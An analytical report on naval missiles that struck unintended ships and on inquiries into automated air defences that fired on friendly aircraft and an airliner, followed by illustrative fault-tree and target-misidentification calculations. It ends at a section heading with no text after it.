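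Defense Mirror's *Iranian Vessel Sinks During Anti Ship Missile Testing 19 Dead* carried a report that the Jamaran had fired too early. State television instead blamed the support ship's crew, which had just lost 19 people, for being too slow. Both accounts can be true, because either error would have the same result. Janes noted that the navy's statements gave no details of the accident. Iranian media also played down the damage, but photographs in The War Zone's *Here’s All That’s Left Of Iranian Navy Ship Struck By Missile* showed that fire had destroyed almost everything above the hull.

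This was probably the easiest of the four accidents to prevent. The Jamaran's crew knew the Konarak was in the area and could have held fire until the Konarak's captain radioed that the ship was at a safe distance.

### Missiles that went past their targets

During the Falklands War, two Argentine navy jets set out to sink a British aircraft carrier with radar-guided Exocet missiles. The missiles instead hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry helicopters and stores. It sank three days later. Twelve of the 149 people on board died, according to Think Defence, a British defence website.

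Peter Blaker, a defence minister, told Parliament that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983).

*Modelling the Argentine Exocet Attack of 25th May 1982*, a self-published reconstruction that draws on research by Gordon Brooks, describes the attack in more detail. The pilots flew low to stay under British radar and climbed twice to search with their own radar. On the second climb, they saw one small echo and two large ones. They picked the largest, passed its position to the missiles, fired and turned for home. Brooks's plots suggest that the small echo was the frigate Ambuscade and the large ones were the carrier Hermes and the Atlantic Conveyor. Hermes was the larger of the two, so the pilots had probably selected the carrier, as they intended.

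British warships had meanwhile fired chaff, clouds of reflective strips that produce a false radar echo. A missile that homes on chaff flies through it, because there is nothing solid to hit, and may start searching again. Think Defence says the missiles did this and then detected the Atlantic Conveyor, which had no chaff.

The decoys may well have saved Hermes, but a missile that has flown through a decoy still has a working seeker and perhaps some fuel, so it endangers any other ship within reach. The British seem not to have studied this risk for the Atlantic Conveyor. According to Hansard (1982), Blaker knew of no assessment of whether the ship's radar echo resembled those of the carriers, and he denied that the navy had placed the ship there to give the Argentines more targets.

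According to the reconstruction, a wrong turn was also to blame. A ship gives its smallest echo end-on, so Hermes turned its bow towards the missiles. The Atlantic Conveyor should have turned its stern to them by steering 40 degrees to port, onto a course of 130 degrees. Instead, Hermes ordered it to steer 040 degrees, which would have put it side-on. Perhaps someone meant to order a turn of 40 degrees and sent a course of 040 by mistake. This is a guess, but neither the admiral in command nor the captain of Hermes could later think of a reason for the order.

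The Board of Inquiry, quoted by Think Defence, found that the ship was turning to port and "passing through approximately 90 degrees" when the missiles struck. If this was its heading, its stern pointed about 40 degrees away from the missiles, and its profile from their direction was roughly two-thirds of its full length. The profile was probably smaller half a minute earlier, when the missiles' seekers were beginning to search. The turn may have made the ship easier to find, but the reconstruction's description of the ship as almost side-on seems exaggerated.

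The board counted two hits, but *HMS Coventry MV Atlantic Conveyor sunk* counts one and says little is known about the other missile.

The Moonlight was much farther from the intended target, the corvette Hanit. Hezbollah fired two or three missiles at the Hanit, which was about 16 kilometres off the Lebanese coast. One hit the corvette and killed four of its crew. According to a 2006 U.S. Naval Institute article, the commander had apparently switched off some of the ship's automated warning and reaction systems because so many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby.

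Another missile hit the merchant ship Moonlight. The Jerusalem Post's *Sailor killed, three missing as Hizbullah, helped by Iran, fires missile*, which cites an Israeli admiral, reported that the ship was 60 kilometres offshore, that it sank and that rescuers saved its 12 Egyptian crew members. Other reports put it between 35 and 70 kilometres offshore.

Carlson argues in *Attack on INS Hanit* that the launchers were almost too close to the corvette. A C-802 climbs to about 250 metres after launch and then descends to a cruising height of 20 or 30 metres. Its stated minimum range is 15 kilometres, so a target at 16 kilometres left almost no margin. Carlson thinks one missile descended too late for its seeker to find the Hanit, flew over the corvette and continued until it found the Moonlight.

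The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests instead that the attackers fired this missile high on purpose, to distract the Hanit's defences. Carlson objects that a C-802 cannot keep flying high after its boost phase. His explanation seems likelier, but he could not check it against the two ships' real tracks because nobody had published their exact positions.

If both ships lay in roughly the same direction from the launcher, the missile flew between 19 and 54 kilometres beyond its target, a flight of one to three minutes. The launch crew apparently worked from coastal radar data and may not have known about the Moonlight, or might not have expected a ship that far behind the target to be in danger. Checking the waters around the Hanit would not have saved the Moonlight, but it would have been saved if the missile had shut itself down after passing the Hanit's expected position.

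In both wars a missile meant for a warship hit a merchant ship, perhaps partly because warships are harder for a radar seeker to find. Warships can fire chaff, turn end-on and, in the Hanit's case, rely on a hull that reflects little radar energy. Carlson thinks the missile that hit the Hanit homed on a loading crane because the crane reflected more strongly than the rest of the ship. Merchant ships seldom have any of these protections, so once a seeker has failed to find the warship, a merchant ship may well return the strongest echo left.

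### What a check or an abort command could have changed

A person decided to fire in all four cases, since launches that nobody intended are classed as a different kind of accident. So it is more useful to ask whether the people who approved each launch had an accurate picture of the area.

In the two exercises, the American crew believed that the water near the hulk was clear, and the Jamaran's crew presumably believed that the Konarak had moved away. A better check could have corrected both beliefs. Nobody was shooting at either crew, so waiting another hour would have done little harm.

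The Argentine pilots and the Hezbollah crew seem to have identified their targets correctly. Their missiles went astray after the launches were approved, so a second officer reviewing the decision would probably have found no mistake. Closing the area to other ships would not have helped much either, because the Atlantic Conveyor was with the carriers to supply the British force and the Moonlight was far from the fighting.

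That leaves an abort command, but probably no one would have used one. The Argentine pilots had already turned for home and had no reason to spare a British supply ship. According to Old Cranwellians, the Argentines thought they had hit Hermes, so they would not have known that anything had gone wrong. The Hezbollah crew would have had to see on radar that the missile had passed the Hanit, notice the Moonlight and act within about three minutes. The people best placed to see that a missile is heading for the wrong ship are usually on that ship and have no way to stop it.

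The seekers could not have corrected the error either, just as the Taiwanese missile could not reject a fishing boat in 2016. The U.S. Naval Institute article describes the C-802 as "centroid-seeking", which means it steers for the middle of whatever echo it has found.

### Recent strikes in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz

Missiles and drones have hit merchant ships in the Red Sea since 2023 and in the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war of 2026. An outsider can't attribute one of these strikes to seeker error without knowing which ship the attackers meant to hit and what kind of weapon was used. Public reports often leave out at least one of these facts.

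The Saudi tanker Amjad may have been attacked by mistake. US Central Command said that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, attacked it and another tanker, the Blue Lagoon I, on 2 September 2024. Tracking data in Bloomberg's *Bahri Denies Tanker was Targeted in Red Sea* (2024) showed the two ships close together, and the Houthis claimed only the attack on the Blue Lagoon I. According to MarineLink's *Houthis Attack More Oil Tankers in the Red Sea, US Military Says*, a source told Reuters that the Amjad was unlikely to have been the direct target.

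All this would fit a missile that homed on the wrong tanker, but the Amjad's owner, Bahri, denied that anyone had targeted or damaged the ship and would not tell Bloomberg whether anything had hit it. TradeWinds, summarising the American statement, attributes the hit on the Amjad to two missiles and the hit on the Blue Lagoon I to a one-way attack drone. If the missiles were flying to set coordinates, no seeker was involved. Tension between the Houthis and Saudi Arabia was already rising, which gave the parties reasons to keep quiet. The evidence is too weak to count the Amjad with the four confirmed cases.

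The Houthis have said that they attack only ships with links to Israel, the United States or Britain. This policy depends on information about ships' owners and operators, which can be wrong or out of date. A missile could therefore hit an unconnected ship even though its seeker found the ship the attackers selected.

Iran has presented several strikes in the Strait of Hormuz as deliberate. On 14 July 2026 the United Arab Emirates said that Iranian cruise missiles had hit two of its tankers, the Mombasa B and the Al Bahiyah, killing one crew member and wounding eight. MarineLink's *Iranian Missiles Hit Two UAE Oil Tankers, One Person Dead* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the tankers "offending". A week earlier, Iran's state broadcaster said that Iranian forces had targeted a Qatari tanker after it ignored repeated warnings (Chouiref, Avcioglu and Sio, *Iran targets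 2 vessels in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

By the attackers' account, these missiles hit their intended targets. That account is good evidence but not proof, because a force that hit the wrong tanker in a busy strait could still claim afterwards that it was an offender.

Other strikes are harder to classify because early reports rarely establish whom the attackers were aiming at. In March 2026 missiles hit the Thai cargo ship Mayuree Naree near the Strait of Hormuz. Omani sailors rescued 20 of the crew and three were missing, according to Rediff's *Thai-flagged ship bound for India attacked in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In August a British maritime reporting centre could say only that an "unknown projectile" had struck a ship leaving the strait, according to Naval Today's *Vessel hit by projectile while transiting Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

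Chouiref and colleagues also reported that some ships were switching off their transponders, the radios that broadcast their identity and position, until they had left the strait. This may hide a ship from attackers, but it also makes anyone planning a shot at a different vessel less likely to know the ship is there.

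## Investigations of automated air defences that fired on friends and civilians

Crews defending a ship against anti-ship missiles may have only a minute or two to identify a contact, and they may die if they wait too long. Software merges radar echoes, IFF replies and shared tracks into one picture, and the officer who decides whether to fire mostly sees this merged picture. In three of the seven cases below, a person relied on a wrong label when approving the shot, and in two others it seems nobody approved the shot.

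### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to their aircraft carrier, the Harry S. Truman, in the Red Sea. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, and Marine Corps Times gives the fullest account of it.

The carrier's strike group had been in the Red Sea for just over a week and had just attacked the Houthis in Yemen for the first time. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that its ships and aircraft then spent several hours fending off anti-ship missiles and attack drones.

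The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a joint exercise before the deployment from ten days to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Nobody from the cruiser helped to plan the strikes on Yemen. Several people in its combat information centre did not know when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or what the Houthis might do in response. When the Houthis struck back sooner than expected, the group reassigned some of its strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

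The equipment for distinguishing friends from enemies was also unreliable. Link 16, the radio data link that American and allied forces use to share tracks, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding weeks and failed again that evening from about six until just after nine. The cruiser's IFF had several intermittent faults. Sometimes the display showed old replies, and sometimes the software failed to match a reply with the right track.

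The watch in the combat information centre then changed at about the same time as a helicopter landed on the cruiser. The landing meant reducing the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shooting. Meanwhile, the early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. People on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, so when the two jets appeared as "unknown" contacts, the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

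The new watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). This was probably worse than having no IFF. The crew thought the system worked, so the lack of a reply made the jets look hostile. A crew that knew its IFF was broken would have had no reason to treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

At 11.25 p.m. the cruiser launched an SM-2, a surface-to-air missile, at a Super Hornet that was serving as a tanker. The two airmen on board saw it rise and assumed it was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, just before it hit. Within about a minute the cruiser fired again, at a second jet that had recently refuelled from the first. The pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed about 30 metres behind the aircraft and fell into the sea. The Washington Times reports that this missile deactivated before impact.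 If someone on the cruiser deactivated it, that was the only successful intervention of the night, but the aircrew's description is equally consistent with a miss. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

The carrier had better information. At 11.25 the strike group's lawyer noticed blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, on a contact that someone had labelled an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who ran the fight for the group's admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

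Those minutes probably made no difference to the first two jets, because both missiles had been launched within about a minute. They mattered for the third jet and any other friendly aircraft still in the air. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the strike group commander exercises "command by negation", meaning the air-defence ship acts on its own judgement unless the commander or his staff object. An operator watching an automatic gun is in a similar position to the commander's staff. Both have to notice a mistake and intervene between the decision and the impact, and the shot goes ahead if they are unsure.

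### What the Navy blamed, and what it blacked out

Investigators mostly blamed the captain. They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose), but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough when a superior was making a mistake.

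The investigation also covers the equipment, which this summary leaves out. Investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). A Navy official told TWZ that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that tracks contacts and controls the missiles on these ships. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF and radar malfunctions. Its claim can be true only in a narrow sense, for example if it means that the missile and its launcher worked properly.

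More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and the Gettysburg is the only one publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet. If many of the others had the same IFF fault, the fault was not enough by itself to cause a shootdown. The crew's mistakes might not have been enough either, since a working IFF would probably have identified the Super Hornets as friendly.

Eyer wrote his account in early 2025, before the Navy released its investigation, and relied on unnamed sources. He says that one operator on the Gettysburg did receive a valid IFF answer from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and someone labelled the jet an incoming missile when the ship detected it again. A second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier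 said over the air-defence radio circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

According to Eyer, undisclosed software faults were delaying three kinds of message: IFF answers, electronic-warfare reports, and the position and identity reports that aircraft send over Link 16. If he is right, a single piece of software could block three apparently independent ways for the crew to recognise a friend. The published findings partly support this, because they include both the IFF faults and a problem with the Link 16 reports. But Eyer also repeats a claim that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all, which would explain the missing report without a software fault. He calls the engagement "inevitable", but he also names several people who could have stopped it, so the investigators' view that it was preventable seems better founded.

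He also describes an interlock in the ship's missile system, which automatically sends an IFF query before any shot and blocks the launch if it receives a valid answer. If the IFF fails and a friend's answer is lost, the interlock does not stop the crew from firing.

According to the published accounts, the captain decided to shoot and the software did not fire by itself. It is less clear how long he had to decide, but he thought he was facing missiles, which would have left him a couple of minutes at most.

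The Gettysburg report is the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released on the Truman's deployment. The Navy removed the names of those responsible, their punishments and many of the conclusions. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," a senior officer told reporters. The circumstances of the captain's departure are also unclear. Marine Corps Times reports that he was relieved of his post in January 2025, while The Washington Times describes a handover after a standard two-year tour. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, publicly accepted blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

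### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

The Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil aircraft shared with the Iranian air force. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain, Will Rogers, authorised the launch because he believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending to attack his ship.

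Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, compared the crew's testimony with data that Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route and answering IFF queries with a civilian code. Crew members had reported that it was descending and gaining speed, and one had reported a military code associated with F-14s. Fogarty thought this code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had aimed his query at the airport and had not moved it to follow the airliner as it flew away.

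Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that people under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. Critics replied that the design was part of the problem. The large screens in front of the captain showed a contact's position and heading, but not its altitude. During the gun battle, someone had to read a number on a small display, wait, and read it again to find out whether the contact was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted Fogarty's main findings but recommended work on a better altitude display.

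Shared track data may have added to the confusion. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the system merged the tracks and kept one number. It later assigned the discarded number, which people on the Vincennes had been using, to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude. Later analysts have suggested that this caused some of the "descending" reports, which is plausible but unproven.

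Other critics blamed the captain. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate Sides, had followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. He later argued that the Vincennes had been too eager to fight. His judgement is hard to reconcile with a purely technical explanation, since his ship had older equipment. But the Sides was not in a gun battle, so we can't tell how well he would have judged the contact in Rogers' place.

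Rogers decided to fire a little under four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. During that time, the correct altitude and the civilian code were available on his ship, and an officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner. The Vincennes radioed repeated warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that an airliner's crew would not hear. The Gettysburg's systems may have lost the correct information, but Rogers' crew had it and reported something different.

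### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot's record in the invasion of Iraq is the clearest example of software misidentifying friendly aircraft as missiles, although the system is land-based. On 23 March 2003 an American battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members.

The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found in its 2004 report that the software had classified the Tornado, based on its flight path, as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They believed the missile was heading for them and fired about a minute after detecting it.

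The board found several contributing causes. The classification criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles in general rather than the threats expected from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery was working alone without its full communications equipment, so its crew could not easily check the contact against what other units saw. Their training had taught them to react quickly to generic threats but had spent too little time on false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have saved the aircraft, but a crew that believed the classification would have thought a missile was likely to hit them if they waited.

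A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a radar after his instruments warned him that it had locked on to his jet. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, without having decided to shoot. By his account, the system was in automatic firing mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were available, without anyone approving the shot. The order resembles "arm and tune" on the Saratoga in 1992, which also had an effect at the weapon that the people who gave it did not intend.

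A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised the poor performance of IFF and the lack of shared information between units. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a missile attack too heavy for people to keep up with, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

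Even an accurate classifier can be dangerous when real missiles are this rare. If the software wrongly labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile on one sortie in 10,000, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would produce about four false missiles over 41,000 sorties. There were nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. Crews should trust an alarm less when the enemy is rarer, but operators who have trained mainly against mass attacks learn to trust it more. The board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it.

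### Phalanx guns, 1991 and 1996

Unlike Aegis or a crew-operated Patriot, Phalanx in automatic mode needs no approval for each target. On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired anti-ship missiles towards the American battleship Missouri, which released chaff. The frigate Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode. According to a Pentagon review of Gulf War friendly-fire incidents, the gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The review recorded no injuries.

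The Jarrett's crew had approved the gun's automatic mode some time earlier, but not the individual burst. The gun correctly detected the chaff, which was not a friendly ship, but it could not account for the friendly ship behind it. An operator might have known the ship was there, but a burst lasts only seconds, so the time for human judgement was before anyone switched the gun to automatic so close to another ship.

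In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft instead of the target it was towing. Both crew members ejected and survived. The investigation reportedly concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early. A person therefore approved the shot without knowing whether the tow aircraft was out of the way. A similar error may have led an Iranian frigate to hit an Iranian support ship in 2020. Neither firing crew was under attack or needed to hurry.

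### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

In the most recent case, which may not have involved automated air defence, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had "mistakenly shot down" the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

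The phrase "air defences" suggested a ground-based system such as Patriot, which Kuwait has, and people at first assumed a repeat of the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003. Within two days, people familiar with the incident told reporters that they suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A video in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) seems to show a fighter close enough behind an F-15E for the fighter's pilot to see it. Nobody has confirmed that the video is authentic.

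A pilot at that distance has evidence that the crews of the Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries lacked. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally send an IFF query and, if they get no friendly reply, go and look. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that he could imagine one accidental shot but not three. He thought a ground controller might have convinced the pilot that the target was an enemy, though he found even this hard to believe. If a controller did misidentify the target, the case would resemble the Gettysburg's, in which a person fired at a contact that others had misidentified.

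Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait from very low altitude, and that the confusion led a Kuwaiti fighter to shoot at the Americans. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports this claim and notes that nobody has corroborated the press report that a single Kuwaiti jet shot down all three. The pilots have an interest in taking credit, though the American statement also mentions Iranian aircraft.

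No official finding on the cause has appeared yet. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses but gives no cause. Until a finding appears, the incident is weak evidence for or against automation.

### What an inquiry can establish

| Case | Role of automation | Who approved the shot | What could have changed the decision | Time available |
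|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked the contact; people identified it | The captain | Its climb and its civilian code | Under four minutes |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Chose the target and fired | Nobody, for that burst | The Missouri's position behind the chaff | Seconds |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Tracked the target and aimed the gun | An officer, reportedly too early | Whether the tow aircraft was clear | No need to hurry |
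| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Classified the contact as a missile | The battery's crew | A working IFF, or contact with other units | About a minute |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a false missile and fired | Nobody, by Scharre's account | Awareness of the firing mode | Unclear |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Merged tracks and IFF answers | The captain | The friendly track visible on the carrier | Unclear; probably minutes at most |
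| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Probably a pilot | An IFF answer or a closer look | Unclear |

Inquiries work best when machines have recorded what the display showed. Without the Aegis tapes, the Vincennes case would depend on the memories of people who honestly believed that the airliner was descending. Records can also show that the right information was available elsewhere, as it was on the Truman. Inquiries are much weaker at showing how much each cause mattered. The Gettysburg inquiry examined a single night on which the change of watch, the faulty IFF and the missed training coincided, whereas laboratory experiments can change one of these factors at a time.

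Hindsight makes these decisions harder to judge, because investigators know from the start that the contact was a friend, and the clues that suggested so stand out. The Gettysburg's crew had "multiple data points" suggesting a friendly aircraft, according to The Washington Times. They also had reasons to think it was a threat, including hours of real missiles and drones and the belief that every friendly aircraft had landed. A fair judgement of the captain would compare his decision with those of other captains who saw similar evidence, fired, and hit a real missile, but nobody holds public inquiries into those cases.

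Secrecy limits how far outsiders can check the findings. When Fogarty's findings came out in 1988, the American government did not disclose that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired. Crowe confirmed this only in 1992, after journalists had reported it. The ship's position matters a great deal to the argument over whether it needed to be in that fight, though it does not change what the altitude display showed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the redactions in the Gettysburg report conceal anything as important. The Navy made those redactions, and it also bought the software, trained the crew and decided how much to blame the captain.

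## Calculations of launch barriers and of the chance of hitting the wrong ship

The public record gives no accident rate, but engineers can estimate one by combining the probabilities of the failures that would have to occur. The calculations below use round numbers chosen for illustration, so the results are not estimates for any real navy. They are useful mainly for showing which inputs matter most.

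### Three barriers with a shared weakness

Suppose a frigate's crew rehearses an attack with live missiles in the launchers, and a sailor presses the launch controls as part of the drill. Three barriers should keep the missile in its tube. During training, software discards launch commands, a relay cuts the launcher's power, and an alarm warns a supervisor to cancel if a real launch sequence begins. Each barrier fails once in 1,000 drills. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail in the same drill once in a billion drills (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

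However, all three barriers work only when the console is in training mode. If someone leaves it in combat mode unnoticed in one of every 10,000 drills, none of the barriers will work in that drill. The risk of a launch per drill is then about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the one in a billion calculated first. A navy that ran 10,000 such drills a year would expect about one unintended launch a year, instead of one in 100,000 years.

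Engineers lay out this kind of reasoning in a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath. An "and" gate joins failures that must all happen, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An "or" gate joins failures that are each sufficient, and their probabilities roughly add up if they are small. In the frigate's tree, an "or" gate at the top joins the wrong mode setting and an "and" gate containing the three separate barrier failures.

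The wrong mode setting is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several safeguards at once. Leaving that branch out of the tree would give a probability of one in a billion, even with correct arithmetic.

Testing the barriers one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because each barrier would fail about 1.1 times in 1,000 drills instead of once, and it would take hundreds of thousands of tests to notice the difference. Testing all three together is more informative but still slow. The crew would have to complete about 30,000 drills without a joint failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that joint failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 drills.

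The tree also shows that money spent on improving the three existing barriers would be wasted. Making each one ten times more reliable would cut the risk on the first branch to one in a trillion but leave the total risk at one in 10,000. Adding a fourth barrier that failed once in 1,000 drills and did not depend on the console's mode would cut the total to about one in ten million. A device plugged into the missile itself could serve as this barrier, much as a simulator kept one of the Taiwanese corvette's two selected missiles from launching in 2016.

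Even the fourth barrier may be less independent than it looks. A crew confused about the drill might both leave the console in combat mode and forget to fit the device. If the device is missing in one in ten of the drills with the wrong mode, the risk is one in 100,000, a hundred times the figure for an independent barrier. The risk depends on how often a barrier fails when the others have already failed, and navies have little data on this because such drills are rare.

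A fault tree also assigns zero probability to any cause the analysts did not think of. One drawn from the Danish Harpoon manual before 1982 would have shown that a missile could not launch while the key was in the captain's safe. Fault trees are therefore better for comparing two designs than for proving that either is safe enough.

### How an old sighting brings in other ships

When a crew fires on purpose, the danger to other ships depends partly on how long ago someone last saw the target. Suppose the target can make 25 knots and the missile's seeker begins to search 30 minutes after the last sighting, including the reporting delay and the missile's flight. The target can then be up to 12.5 nautical miles from where it was seen, anywhere in a circle of about 491 square nautical miles (π × 12.5²).

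With one neutral ship per 100 square nautical miles, the circle contains 4.9 neutrals on average. If ships are scattered independently at a constant average density, the number of neutrals varies from shot to shot according to a Poisson distribution. With *n* neutrals present, a missile that selects a ship at random selects the target with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Averaged over a Poisson distribution with mean λ, this probability is (1 − e^−λ)/λ, which is about 20 per cent when λ is 4.9. The missile would select a neutral in the other 80 per cent of shots.

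Now add recognition software that accepts 95 per cent of true targets and 5 per cent of neutrals. The expected number of wrongly accepted neutrals is 4.9 × 0.05, or about 0.245. The three possible outcomes are then:

- The missile picks the target in 0.95 × (1 − e^−0.245)/0.245 of shots, or 84 per cent.
- It attacks nothing if the software rejects both the target and every neutral, which happens in 0.05 × e^−0.245 of shots, or 4 per cent.
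- It picks a neutral in the remaining 12 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the original sighting was correct, that the target is still in the circle and equally likely to be anywhere in it, and that the seeker examines every ship there. It also assumes that the software's errors on different ships are independent, and that the missile is equally likely to select any ship the software accepts.

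The results change quickly with the age of the sighting, because the area grows with the square of the time:

| Minutes since sighting | Area (square nautical miles) | Neutrals expected | Right ship, random choice | Right ship, with software | Wrong ship, with software | No attack, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 0.5 | 77% | 94% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 30 | 491 | 4.9 | 20% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
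| 60 | 1,963 | 19.6 | 5% | 61% | 38% | 2% |
| 90 | 4,418 | 44.2 | 2% | 38% | 61% | 1% |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 per cent because of rounding.)

The software is the same in every row, but it examines more neutral ships as the circle grows. At 90 minutes, it wrongly accepts an average of 2.2 neutrals, and there is only one real target. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The Patriot crews in Iraq faced it too, because real missiles were so rare.

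When the expected number of wrongly accepted neutrals is small, the share of missiles that pick the wrong ship is roughly half that number. Halving the traffic density, the search area or the software's false-acceptance rate therefore roughly halves that share. A commander can't change the software on the day, but can wait for a new sighting or refuse to fire in busy water.

The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) illustrates the same point on land with a hypothetical armed drone that recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for one. In an area with one armoured vehicle and ten buses, an object the drone identified as an armoured vehicle would be about as likely to be a bus. With ten armoured vehicles and one bus, only about 1 per cent of the objects it identified as armoured vehicles would be buses.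 The article's author, law professor Charles Trumbull, suggests flying at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping the drone at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses park. The first step reduces the harm from a mistake and the second reduces the number of buses the drone sees, but neither makes it better at recognising them.

### Most wrong choices happen after the software has found the target

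In the 30-minute case, a missile picks a neutral ship in 11.9 per cent of shots. This share includes about 10.8 percentage points in which the software accepted both the real target and the neutral ship, and the missile chose the neutral. In the other 1.1 points, the software missed the real target. Raising its success rate on true targets from 95 to 100 per cent would therefore only reduce the wrong-ship share to slightly above 11 per cent.

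Allowing the missile to attack only when its software accepts exactly one ship would help much more. The share of missiles that attack the wrong ship would fall from 12 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the share that pick the right ship would also fall, from 84 to 74 per cent, and a quarter of the missiles would attack nothing. Whether a navy would accept this probably depends on whether it is firing at the edge of a shipping lane or defending itself in an empty ocean.

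If the crew also knows the target's course to within 30 degrees either way, the missile needs to search only a sixth of the circle, and the wrong-ship share in the 30-minute case falls to about 2 per cent. The target may have turned, but even if it has left the area, the software of a missile searching only that sixth will accept a neutral ship as its target in just 4 per cent of shots. In the rest, the missile will find nothing to attack and be wasted. A narrow search therefore protects neutral ships even when the crew is wrong about the target.

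### Where the model breaks

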